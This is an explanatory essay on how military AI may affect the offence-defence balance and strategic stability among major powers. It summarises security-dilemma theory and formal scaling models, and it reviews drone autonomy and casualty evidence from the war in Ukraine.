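# Military AI, the offence-defence balance and stability between major powers

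## The offence-defence balance and what makes rivalry stable

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work for armed forces that used to need human perception or judgement, such as steering a drone, recognising a tank in a photograph, finding a flaw in an enemy's network or ranking a commander's options. Governments and scholars worry about its effect on relations between the major powers, above all the United States, China and Russia, and they discuss it in terms that strategists developed decades earlier for ships, tanks and nuclear missiles. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms in peacetime. Both ideas stem from an older question of why countries that want only to be left alone so often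 end up armed against each other.

### Two neighbours

In what political scientists call the security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even between two neighbouring countries that are content with their borders. Suppose one raises a few armoured brigades in case the other turns hostile. The other can count the brigades but cannot check the intention behind them, and tanks that can repel an invasion can also lead one, so it raises brigades of its own. Both countries have then spent money without becoming safer.

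The standard account is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jervis (1978). One of his cases is the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any colony and block any rival's trade. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, British ministers correctly saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them, but they often overlooked that German colonies and merchant ships were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

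Satisfied states fall into this trap mostly because of what could happen if they guess wrong about each other. Each neighbour would most like both to show restraint, but dreads staying disarmed while the other arms. A country that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack has to act on the first ambiguous sign of menace, while one that could survive the attack has time to wait and see.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence is easier. He defines offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbours only slightly less so. If the two kinds of force look different,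 a peaceful state can buy defensive forces without alarming anybody, and a state that starts buying offensive forces gives its neighbours warning. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best protection | The security dilemma persists, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
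| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history came closest to the top right cell. Europe before 1914 resembled the top left, even though the weapons of the day strongly favoured defence, as trenches and machine guns would show. Bismarck's quick victories had taught leaders that attacking worked, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. Jervis argues that if they had understood the weapons, they would have been in the safest cell of the four.

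### What it costs to keep up

Ease of attack is partly a matter of money. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Early analyses of the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 suggested that anti-tank missiles had made defence cheap, and Jervis gives the prices: $20,000 for a missile, half a million dollars for a tank. Suppose that a defender uses up five missiles for every tank it stops. It has spent $100,000 to offset $500,000, a ratio of 0.2, or twenty cents on the dollar. It would have to get through twenty-five missiles per tank before the two sides broke even. (Closer study of the war soon cast doubt on the optimism, and Jervis declined to give a verdict.)

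The ratio matters because it determines whether an arms race keeps escalating. When defence costs less than attack, a state can answer a neighbour's build-up with a smaller one and be as safe as before. If that response alarms the neighbour, it can restore its own safety with a build-up that is smaller still, and the race dies down. When defence costs more than the attack it must offset, each response has to be larger than the build-up that prompted it, so the race escalates. Scholars dispute how well anyone can measure such ratios for a whole war, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

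### Going first

First-strike advantage, which is what a side gains by attacking first instead of being attacked, is distinct from the ease of conquest. Jervis included two questions in the offence-defence balance: how many dollars of defence offset a dollar of offence, and whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike or to absorb the other side's blow. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann separated the two in a 1998 article on how to measure the balance. Later writers have good reason to follow them, because first-strike advantage can be large where conquest is hard and absent where it is easy.

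Suppose two countries have strong armies dug in along their border and bombers parked in the open behind them. An invasion would be slow and ruinous for either, but whichever country strikes the other's airfields first gains a great deal. If both instead rely on siege guns that can batter down any fortress but take months to haul into place, attack is easy, but starting a few days earlier brings no advantage.

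Weapons create an incentive to strike first when an enemy can destroy them before their owner uses them. Bombers that are easy to shoot down only after take-off create no such incentive. Jervis notes that in 1914 mines, submarines and coastal fortifications kept the fleets safe in harbour, so each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies raced to move first.

### Crises and arms races

Strategists judge stability mainly by how much a side would gain from going first, although officials use the word loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cites an American negotiator's observation that "strategic stability" has at least three uses: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and, most broadly, peaceful and harmonious relations. American officials have mostly used the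 narrowest definition. Russian officials have extended the term to cover imbalances in conventional forces, and many Chinese writers have doubted that a concept built on symmetry fits two countries as unequal as China and the United States. Diplomats from the three countries can therefore agree on a statement about stability but mean different things by it.

Acton argues for defining stability precisely. He calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the logic at length in 1960. If striking first brings a real advantage, each side's fear that the other will strike becomes a reason to strike. Arms-race stability, the peacetime counterpart, holds when neither side has reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal out of fear that the opponent would gain from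 striking first in some future crisis.

The same fear drives both, but the responses take different amounts of time. A frightened government can launch within minutes or hours. Within days it can put its forces on alert, as China did in October 1969 when the defence minister, Lin Biao, expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months it can move weapons it already owns. Nikita Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, and Acton counts this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. Over years, a government can build submarines and mobile launchers that are harder to hit.

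Hoag, writing from the National War College in 1961, warned that measures that supposedly strengthen deterrence in the short run may jeopardise it in the long run. A measure can also have conflicting effects within a single crisis. For example, sending mobile missiles out of their bases protects them, but it also looks like preparation for war and raises the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

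Some strategists rejected this way of thinking. They argued that wars begin over politics and that it is naive to think a country attacks mainly because it misreads the other side's missiles. Acton agrees that wars begin over politics but denies that this undermines the case for crisis stability. Nobody claimed that vulnerable weapons cause wars by themselves, only that once relations have broken down for some other reason, it would be much better if no one felt pressed to shoot first. The same limit applies to claims about AI, since software that weakens crisis stability makes a bad confrontation more dangerous but need not have caused it.

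### Surviving the first blow

Nuclear strategists' main remedy was second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If each of two rivals can destroy the other's cities even after the worst attack the other can launch, neither gains by attacking, because its own cities would be destroyed in return. They also have no need to hurry in a crisis, because enough of their weapons would survive an attack to retaliate.

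Jervis describes the result as equivalent to a world in which defence dominates, although no one can actually defend. Both sides can have this kind of security at once. It is also fairly cheap. In the late 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. This security also lasts through large changes in the other side's arsenal, because a state can offset its rival's expensive preparations for a first strike by spending much less on protecting its own weapons.

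By this logic, counterforce, meaning attack aimed at an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, is more destabilising than a threat to cities, even though it sounds more humane, because it makes the enemy fear for its deterrent. Defences around cities are threatening for the same reason, since they might let their owner strike first and then intercept the weakened retaliation. Missile submarines were the most stabilising weapons by this standard. In the 1970s their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and the submarines were no use for hunting the other side's submarines, so each country could build as many as it liked without endangering the other's deterrent.

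The historian Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writes that these ideas arguably provided the intellectual basis for the American-Soviet agreements of 1972, which limited missile defences and long-range missiles. He is less sure that they describe what the United States was doing. In July 1961 Schelling, the thinker most closely associated with stability, sent President Kennedy a memorandum on Berlin. It recommended that any use of nuclear weapons be a form of bargaining, meant to raise the shared risk until Moscow backed down. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later called this approach "a mug's game". He argued that if three weapons drew six in reply, and six drew twelve, somebody would sooner or later decide to seek the advantage of a first strike.

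Gavin's objection is strongest when applied to the defence of allies. Mutual vulnerability gives each power a strong reason not to attack the other's homeland. It does much less to settle disputes over places that one side has promised to protect and the other wants, such as West Berlin, and there powers are tempted to make the situation less stable on purpose. Jervis had conceded a version of this point, since his argument covers the defence of the homeland and great powers have interests well beyond it.

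### Where AI fits

Military AI covers at least four kinds of system. Autonomous weapon systems, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems sort intelligence, propose targets or recommend actions to a human who decides. Cyber tools find flaws in computer networks, which the tools' users may then exploit or repair. Surveillance systems detect objects and patterns in more satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals than human analysts could review.

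Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, calls AI "a family of general purpose technologies" and argues that its effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as the technology itself. AI therefore has no single offence-defence balance, because the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. Recognition software that helps a dug-in platoon hit advancing vehicles favours the defender, but similar software that searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers helps a state hoping to disarm a nuclear rival.

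Railways raised the same difficulty. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage". If Russia built one and Britain did not, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. A Russian staff officer would presumably have called Russia's railway defensive and Britain's offensive. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money without gaining an advantage, but the memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

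Software undermines the other variable, whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, even more. Telling them apart was never easy. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked between the wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one is looking at, and Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 would have been impossible without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem clearly defensive. Still, states can learn something from hardware. A fort cannot cross a border. The United States and Israel worried less about the short-range aircraft Moscow gave Egypt than they would have about long-range bombers, because short-range aircraft cannot reach deep into a neighbour's territory. Jervis also expected peaceful states to get warning, because offensive forces usually take a long time to build and are hard to hide while being built.

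A program has no range or weight for an observer to measure. Two drones of the same make may differ only in the rules for which targets they may choose, and an operator can change those rules with an update the night before an attack. Software that spots incoming missiles can run on the same chips in the same building as software that spots missile launchers. A state can copy either quickly, so a neighbour may see no long build-up. The neighbour also learns little from purchases, because most of what goes into military AI, from chips to engineers, has plenty of commercial value. Jervis observed that new transport links alarmed governments most when they had no commercial value and so could only have a military purpose.

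Military AI removes only some of the clues that help a rival tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Much military software acts through machines, so a rival can still count launchers, estimate the range of drones and watch where units deploy. A short-range interceptor remains mainly defensive whatever software it runs. The distinction is hardest to draw in cyber operations and in analysis or advice, where there is hardly any equipment to count.

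### Four routes to instability

AI could unsettle relations between major powers in four ways. First, it could change how difficult and expensive it is to take ground, sink ships or break into networks, and therefore whether a defender can keep up. Second, it could increase the gain from striking first, most dangerously if better surveillance exposes nuclear forces that used to be safe because nobody could find them. Third, it could contribute to errors in a crisis. Acton points out that Cold War models of first-strike incentives tended to leave out emotion, pressure, bad advice and miscalculation, partly because nobody could quantify them, and software that advises commanders at speed bears on all four. Fourth, it could change what governments believe about future strength. A government that expects a rival's AI to carry it far ahead may race or even start a war early, whether or not the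 technology ever performs as feared. Governments in 1914 similarly acted on a belief that attackers had the advantage, which the war proved wrong.

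## Measuring the balance, and how it shifts as forces grow

Scholars disagree about how to measure the relative ease of attack and defence, but they usually use a ratio. Under the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition, the offence-defence balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million on its forces to beat a defender that has spent $1 million. This definition makes sense only if the ratio is the same at every scale, so that $3 billion is just enough to beat $1 billion.

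The balance can shift when attacker and defender both grow, even if they grow in proportion. Half a border wall, for example, is worth much less than half as much as a whole one, because an attacker can go round the end. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German plan of 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both countries had put in twice the resources. They study this effect in general and expect it to matter more as AI spreads, because a state can copy software, and perhaps build small robots, much faster than it can raise an army.

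### Two measures

Let A stand for what the attacker invests, D for what the defender invests, and S for how well the attack goes. A contest success function, F, gives the result that the attacker can expect from any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

The analyst chooses the units. S might be square kilometres taken, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. A and D might be dollars, armoured divisions or the hardship of paying for them.

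Garfinkel and Dafoe build two measures of the balance from this function. For the first, ratio-for-success, pick a result S* that would satisfy the attacker, find the smallest investment with which it can expect that result against a given defender, and divide the defender's investment by it:

ratio-for-success = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A value of 2 means that the attacker can get its way for half of what the defender spent. A value of 1/3 means that it has to spend three times as much. The second measure, success-from-a-ratio, holds relative spending fixed instead. It is the result the attacker can expect when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker does:

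success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

When R* is 1, this is how well an attacker does against an equal opponent. Both measures can change as D grows, whereas Lynn-Jones's ratio could not. In offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling), growth on both sides first favours offence and later defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in two very different kinds of attack.

### Ten ways across a border

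In a simple example, an invader has ten places where it might cross a border. At most one unit of force can usefully be used at each place, because in a larger force vehicles would get in each other's way and be easy targets for enemy artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs more than twice their strength at a given place to break through. (The traditional rule of thumb is three to one.) The defender cannot tell where the attack will come.

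Under these conditions, the defender does best to spread its forces evenly, and the attacker does best to fill as many places as it can to the limit and send nothing to the rest. The attacking force that gets through at each place equals the attacker's strength there minus twice the defender's, or zero if that is negative.

If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units in each place. The attacker sends its whole unit to one place, loses 0.2 overcoming the defenders, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 in each place. The attacker strikes two places, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 through. The table continues up to five units, and its last column gives the ratio-for-success for an attacker that wants to get one unit across.

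| Force on each side | Defenders in each place | Total that breaks through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | Success impossible |

Doubling both armies from one unit to two helps the attacker, but doubling them again to four hurts it. When the defenders are spread thin, the attacker can use surprise to outnumber them heavily wherever it strikes. Once the defender has half a unit at every place, surprise no longer helps, because the attacker cannot use more than one unit at any place. A bigger army would not help either, since even an attacker with ten units, enough to fill all ten places, would fail at every one.

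This model greatly simplifies war, but the idea behind it is old. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each mile of front, and that below this number the attacker can always find a weak point. In 1991 Stephen Biddle and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses built a far more elaborate model, with several dozen parameters, in which the attacker's prospects also improve at first as both armies grow, then get worse.

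The Normandy landings illustrate the mechanism. The Allies used a long campaign of deception to make Germany spread its troops along the coast, then struck five beaches, where they outnumbered the defenders. They still lost several times as many men as the Germans, and on Sword Beach they were so crowded that they got in each other's way. If both sides had had much larger forces, Germany might have been able to hold every beach where it thought a landing was plausible. With much smaller forces, the Allies might have landed too few men to achieve anything inland. However, two models that agree and a reasonable account of one landing are weaker evidence than a test against the record of actual battles would be.

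### Flaws nobody has found yet

The second kind of attack exploits zero-days and needs no front line. A zero-day is a flaw in software that its makers and users do not know about and so have not repaired. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows.

Suppose that a defender's systems contain N flaws, and that attacker and defender search for them independently. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left to find. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. In this model of Garfinkel and Dafoe, the attacker can expect to end up with

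E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides make an effort of 2, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of the total, so the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when both efforts are 5, falls back to 1.6 at 8, and reaches zero at 10, because the defender has then found every flaw.

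The model helps with a long-running dispute among security researchers. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, since an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. If software contains a thousand flaws and each side finds two, he is right, because the attacker would still keep, on average, 1.996 of its two. He would be wrong if both sides could find nine hundred. A 2017 RAND Corporation study supports Rescorla's claim that two parties seldom find the same flaw, but it does not settle the matter, and it describes the methods in use at the time.

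Automated tools could help each side find more flaws, which at first favours the attacker. They may also lead both sides to find the same flaws, if they run similar programs over the same code, and this favours the defender. If both find the same five flaws out of ten, for example, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

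### When growth ends up favouring the defender

A border and a computer program have little in common, so it is worth asking what produces the same curve in both. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the target of any attack as a set of openings, each of which both sides can cover to a greater or lesser extent. They then give four conditions that are jointly enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

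- Local defence superiority: if the defender covers an opening as fully as possible, an attack through it achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every opening that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one opening much better than the defender does, and so to get something through.
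- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole succeeds to some extent if it succeeds at any one opening, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Saturation is the condition that they doubt in the case of missile defence. Imagine a warship that relies on interceptors. The attacker fires A missiles, the ship fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

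E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Let P be 0.8 and Q be 0.5. If ten missiles meet ten interceptors, the ship will take one hit on average. If a hundred missiles meet a hundred interceptors, it will take ten. Giving the ship two interceptors for every missile cuts these figures to 0.2 and 2, but the number of hits still grows in proportion to the size of the exchange. Hits would begin to fall as the exchange grew only if the ship could fill the air around it with interceptors so densely that no missile could get past. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this implausible, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only a limited number. They expect growth in the number of missiles to favour the attacker however large the exchange becomes.

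Against a drone swarm, the defender again has to stop many small objects before they reach a target. But unlike an interceptor missile, a defending drone can hover near what it protects, coordinate closely with nearby drones and take on several attackers in turn. Defending drones might therefore be able to saturate the air around a target, in which case very large swarms on both sides would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. They also assume that defenders would stop drones mainly with other drones, and the result matters less if guns prove more effective. They wrote in 2019, before the war in Ukraine supplied much evidence about drones in combat.

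### What the curves assume

The calculations so far assume that both sides grow together, but they do not have to be equal. An invader with twice the defender's force gets exactly twice as much through as the table above shows at each step, and still fails completely when the defender reaches five units. But the defender does have to keep growing. If it stays at two units while the invader goes from two to ten, the breakthrough keeps rising, from 1.2 to 6. Likewise, an attacker that can find all ten flaws in a program will keep eight of them if the defender can find only two. This is a practical worry with AI because the best tools for finding flaws may reach some defenders long after they reach some attackers.

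Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, would call one country's lead in military technology a change in the balance of power, not in the offence-defence balance. People often say that tanks favoured offence in the 1930s, when Germany had worked out how to use them and its neighbours had not. By the 1970s and 1980s, both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had tanks and knew how to use them, and the conventional view was that defenders had the advantage. Similarly, if one country pulls ahead in military AI and could overrun its neighbours, they have as much to fear whichever balance has changed. But that country's lead tells us very little about whether AI makes attack easier than defence.

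The models also hold the number of openings constant. If the border had twenty places to cross instead of ten, equal forces of five would let 2.5 units through instead of none. Longer-range weapons have much the same effect as a longer border, since they let the attacker choose among targets far behind the front. In software, the number of openings can grow as programmers add code. At equal efforts of 8, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws if there are ten in all, but 6.4 if there are forty. The long-run gain for defenders therefore depends on their finding flaws faster than anyone creates them, as Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge. It is unclear whether AI will help or hurt defenders here, because it can write code as well as inspect it.

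Finally, the general model with its four conditions covers a single round, in which both sides commit everything at once. Real attackers come in waves, and real defenders rush reinforcements to the place under attack, or repair a flaw after the first victim reports it. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic mechanism still holds when reinforcements are added to the invasion model. They only conjecture that the general model's pattern would hold over several rounds, and say they have not explored this in depth. The gap matters most for missiles and drones, where an attacker can send a cheap first wave to exhaust the defender's ammunition.

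### Why a balance in the middle may be the worst

Nothing so far shows that easier attack makes the world more dangerous, though most theorists think it does. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and Jervis's account of the security dilemma suggests the same. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree that war becomes more likely, but find that states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier.

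The model has two identical states. In each period, both choose how much to spend on arms, see what the other has chosen, and decide whether to attack. Arms are useless except in war, so every dollar spent on them is a loss. A single number, m, describes the offence-defence balance. When m is 1, an attacker and a defender with equal arms have equal chances. When m is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance, and when m is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's.

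If m is very low, a few arms are enough to make an attack unattractive. As m rises, each state has to spend more to deter the other. Eventually no level of arms that a state can afford will deter an attack, and there is war. This is the left side of the U, and it fits what most theorists have said.

On the right side, two things make wars less costly as m rises further. First, extra arms add less to a side's chance of winning. Suppose the two sides are equally armed and the attacker adds ten per cent. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent when m is 1, but only from 90 to about 90.8 per cent when m is 9, because by then the outcome depends mostly on who attacked. States therefore put less of their wealth into the war. Second, wars get shorter. In the model a war is a series of operations, each with a probability of 1/(m + 1) of ending in stalemate and leading to another.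 On average a war takes two operations when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 10.

States are worst off in between. They carry a heavy burden of arms in peacetime, and their wars are large and long. Bressler and colleagues illustrate the difference with Napoleon. In 1805 he marched on Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In Russia, where distance and poor farmland favoured the defender, he thought he needed to gather 685,000 men first, and by the end of the campaign most of them had died, deserted or been captured.

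Welfare recovers on the right side of the U because the winner absorbs the loser and never has to arm against it again, as the kingdom of Qin did when it conquered the rest of China between 230 and 221 BC. Total welfare rises, but one of the two states no longer exists. Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this result, stressing that strong defence is the best case, that leaders have often expected a quick victory and got years of attrition, and that a voluntary union would be better than conquest.

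There is also an exception, which may apply to the major powers. If war would do a state so much harm that it would prefer peace even to certain victory, it has no reason to attack, however easy attacking is. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for much of the world. If so, AI could make conventional attack much easier without giving the United States, China or Russia a reason to invade one another. But this holds only while each can still retaliate after a first strike. The model also doesn't cover wars that start by accident.

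### Did easier conquest cause more wars?

Fearon thought it virtually impossible to measure the overall balance by looking at weapons. Several innovations usually arrive at once and have opposing effects, as better rifles and faster troop movements did in the nineteenth century. The same innovation can help one state to attack and another to defend, and a weapon's effect depends on how armies use it. He proposed judging the balance by how wars unfold instead. Defence has the advantage if wars are long and indecisive, and offence does if they are short and end in decisive battles.

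By this test, defence was strong between 1648 and 1789, when armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, and offence was stronger between 1815 and 1913. Using data compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy, Fearon found that the later period had fewer wars, although the standard view implies it should have had more.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
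| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Less than 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in such wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |

Fearon's explanation is that stronger offence makes the outcome of a war more variable, and that rulers who care above all about surviving dislike that risk. An eighteenth-century king who went to war could expect to win or lose a frontier town, but after Napoleon, a ruler might take the enemy's capital or lose his own, along with his throne.

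He gives a numerical example. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is the square root of the share of territory he controls, so that losing his last province would hurt him much more than gaining an extra one would please him. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value to him is 0.5, and he will accept a settlement that gives him a quarter of the territory. If war has a third, equally likely outcome, a stalemate that leaves him with half, its expected value rises to 0.57 and he will accept no less than 32 per cent. Two such rulers therefore have more room for a deal when a stalemate is impossible. Both then prefer to war any settlement that gives each of them between 25 and 75 per cent of the territory, compared with 32 to 68 per cent when a stalemate is possible.

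Four wars is a small sample, and the nineteenth century differed from the eighteenth in many ways. Fearon concedes that his test partly measures decisiveness, which is not quite the same as the relative ease of attack. He also reports evidence that war is less likely where attack is harder. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in one standard dataset, 59 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them, as one would expect if distance protects the defender. As of 1997, when he was writing, the great powers had not fought each other since nuclear weapons made conquest nearly impossible. The faster armies that make defeat more complete can also increase the gain from striking first, which pushes towards war. In 1914 leaders expected quick and decisive campaigns and went to war anyway. Fearon's figures are a good reason to doubt that easier attack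 always means more war, but they do not establish that it always means less.

Other sceptics doubt that the balance moves much at all. Tabarrok argued this in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, partly from a graph of death rates in conflict that shows no long-run trend even though weapons have changed greatly. O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, grants that the lack of a trend hints at an interesting kind of stability, though the graph's logarithmic scale makes it harder to judge how stable the rates have been. His main objection is that deaths in conflict do not measure the offence-defence balance.

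Fearon's figures support O'Keefe. Average battle deaths fell by about three quarters between Fearon's two periods, while offence, by his test, grew stronger. Deaths depend on how often states fight, how large their armies are and how long they fight, as well as on whether offence or defence has the advantage. A death rate can be low because no state dares to attack, or because attackers win within weeks. The balance could therefore shift a lot, or not at all, while the death rate stayed flat.

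### How far anyone can forecast it

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, accept that forecasts of the balance have a poor record, citing the misjudgement before 1914. But they think some changes are easier to forecast than others, and they borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative change. A qualitative change introduces a new form of force, such as the first dreadnought battleships. A quantitative change adds more of an existing form, as Britain and Germany did when they raced to build dreadnoughts. New forms of force call for new tactics, and both sides work these out by trial and error, which limits what anyone can know in advance. Adding more of an existing form has more regular effects, and OD-scaling is meant as a guide to those.

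AI will bring both kinds of change, and Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that the largest effect may come from a qualitative change that nobody has foreseen. Even to predict the effect of a purely quantitative change, a forecaster has to know both the shape of the curve and where the two sides are on it. Suppose that attacker and defender each double the number of flaws they find, from 5 to 10. If the software contains ten flaws, the number that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss falls from 2.5 to zero. If it contains a hundred, that number rises from 4.75 to 9. Whether the same improvement in tools helps the attacker or the defender therefore depends on how many flaws nobody has found yet.

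## Drones and autonomous weapons in battle

Scholars can now compare theories of attack and defence on land with more than four years of fighting in Ukraine, where drones cause most of the casualties. One of the most common weapons there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter loaded with explosives. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it by radio into a soldier or a vehicle. The drone is cheap, but both armies use jammers to drown the pilot's signal in noise. The signal is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low and the jammer is near.

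### What AI adds to a cheap drone

Homing software guides the drone over those last few hundred metres. While the link still works, the pilot marks a target on the screen. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, so the drone keeps going if jamming cuts the link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. It reports that drones in combat could recognise a target from about 1 km away, up from 300 metres. The software comes on a small module that fits many kinds of drone, and soldiers need between half an hour and a day to learn to use it.

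Recognition software can find a target as well as follow it. It compares the camera's picture with examples of tanks, trucks and guns from its training. The Hornet, an attack drone from a partnership of Ukrainian and American companies, costs roughly $6,000 and flies up to 150 km. According to CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study of the war up to June 2026, the drone identifies targets by day and night, tells decoys from real vehicles by their shape, surface and heat, and steers itself in the last part of its flight.

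A third use of AI would let one operator run several craft at once, with the drones dividing the work among themselves.

Of the three, homing is the best established. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, dates its large-scale use on Ukraine's short-range drones to 2025 and on its fixed-wing, medium-range drones to 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian example, the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes on a target after its operator has chosen one. Its developers announced serial production in May 2025. Recognition is also in regular use at longer ranges. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports seeing it in nearly every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine's drone units publicise.

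Ground robots are further behind. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of them remotely. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade had tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission, which the outlet's headline calls a world first. In early 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with drone swarms, and no swarm whose drones could communicate, decide and adapt together.

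Most of these drones are not autonomous weapon systems, because a person picks the target before the software takes over. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calls this "task-level autonomy". But one of the experts UNN interviewed says that an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it independently searches for and identifies a target. If nobody then confirms the choice, the drone is an autonomous weapon system. The same expert expects operators to remain involved for some time, because a drone that flies 200 km alone may develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

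### The evidence from the front

CSIS puts the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes an average of between six and seven drones under manual control and fewer than one and a half with autonomous navigation. This roughly matches CSIS's other claim, that one or two drones can now achieve what used to take eight or nine.

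The size of the gain depends heavily on the hit rate without the software. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent multiplies hits by five, but a rise from 40 to 75 per cent less than doubles them. Some of those CSIS interviewed were also drone makers, who have a commercial interest in reporting large gains. A trial in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without the software would be better evidence.

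Official casualty figures are more plentiful but no easier to interpret. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports a count by Ukraine's defence ministry that runs to late October. According to Ukrainian figures, 46,230 Russian soldiers were killed or irrecoverably wounded in September, 32,739 of them (about 70 per cent) by drones. CSIS cites estimates that put the share of casualties caused by drones at over 90 per cent.

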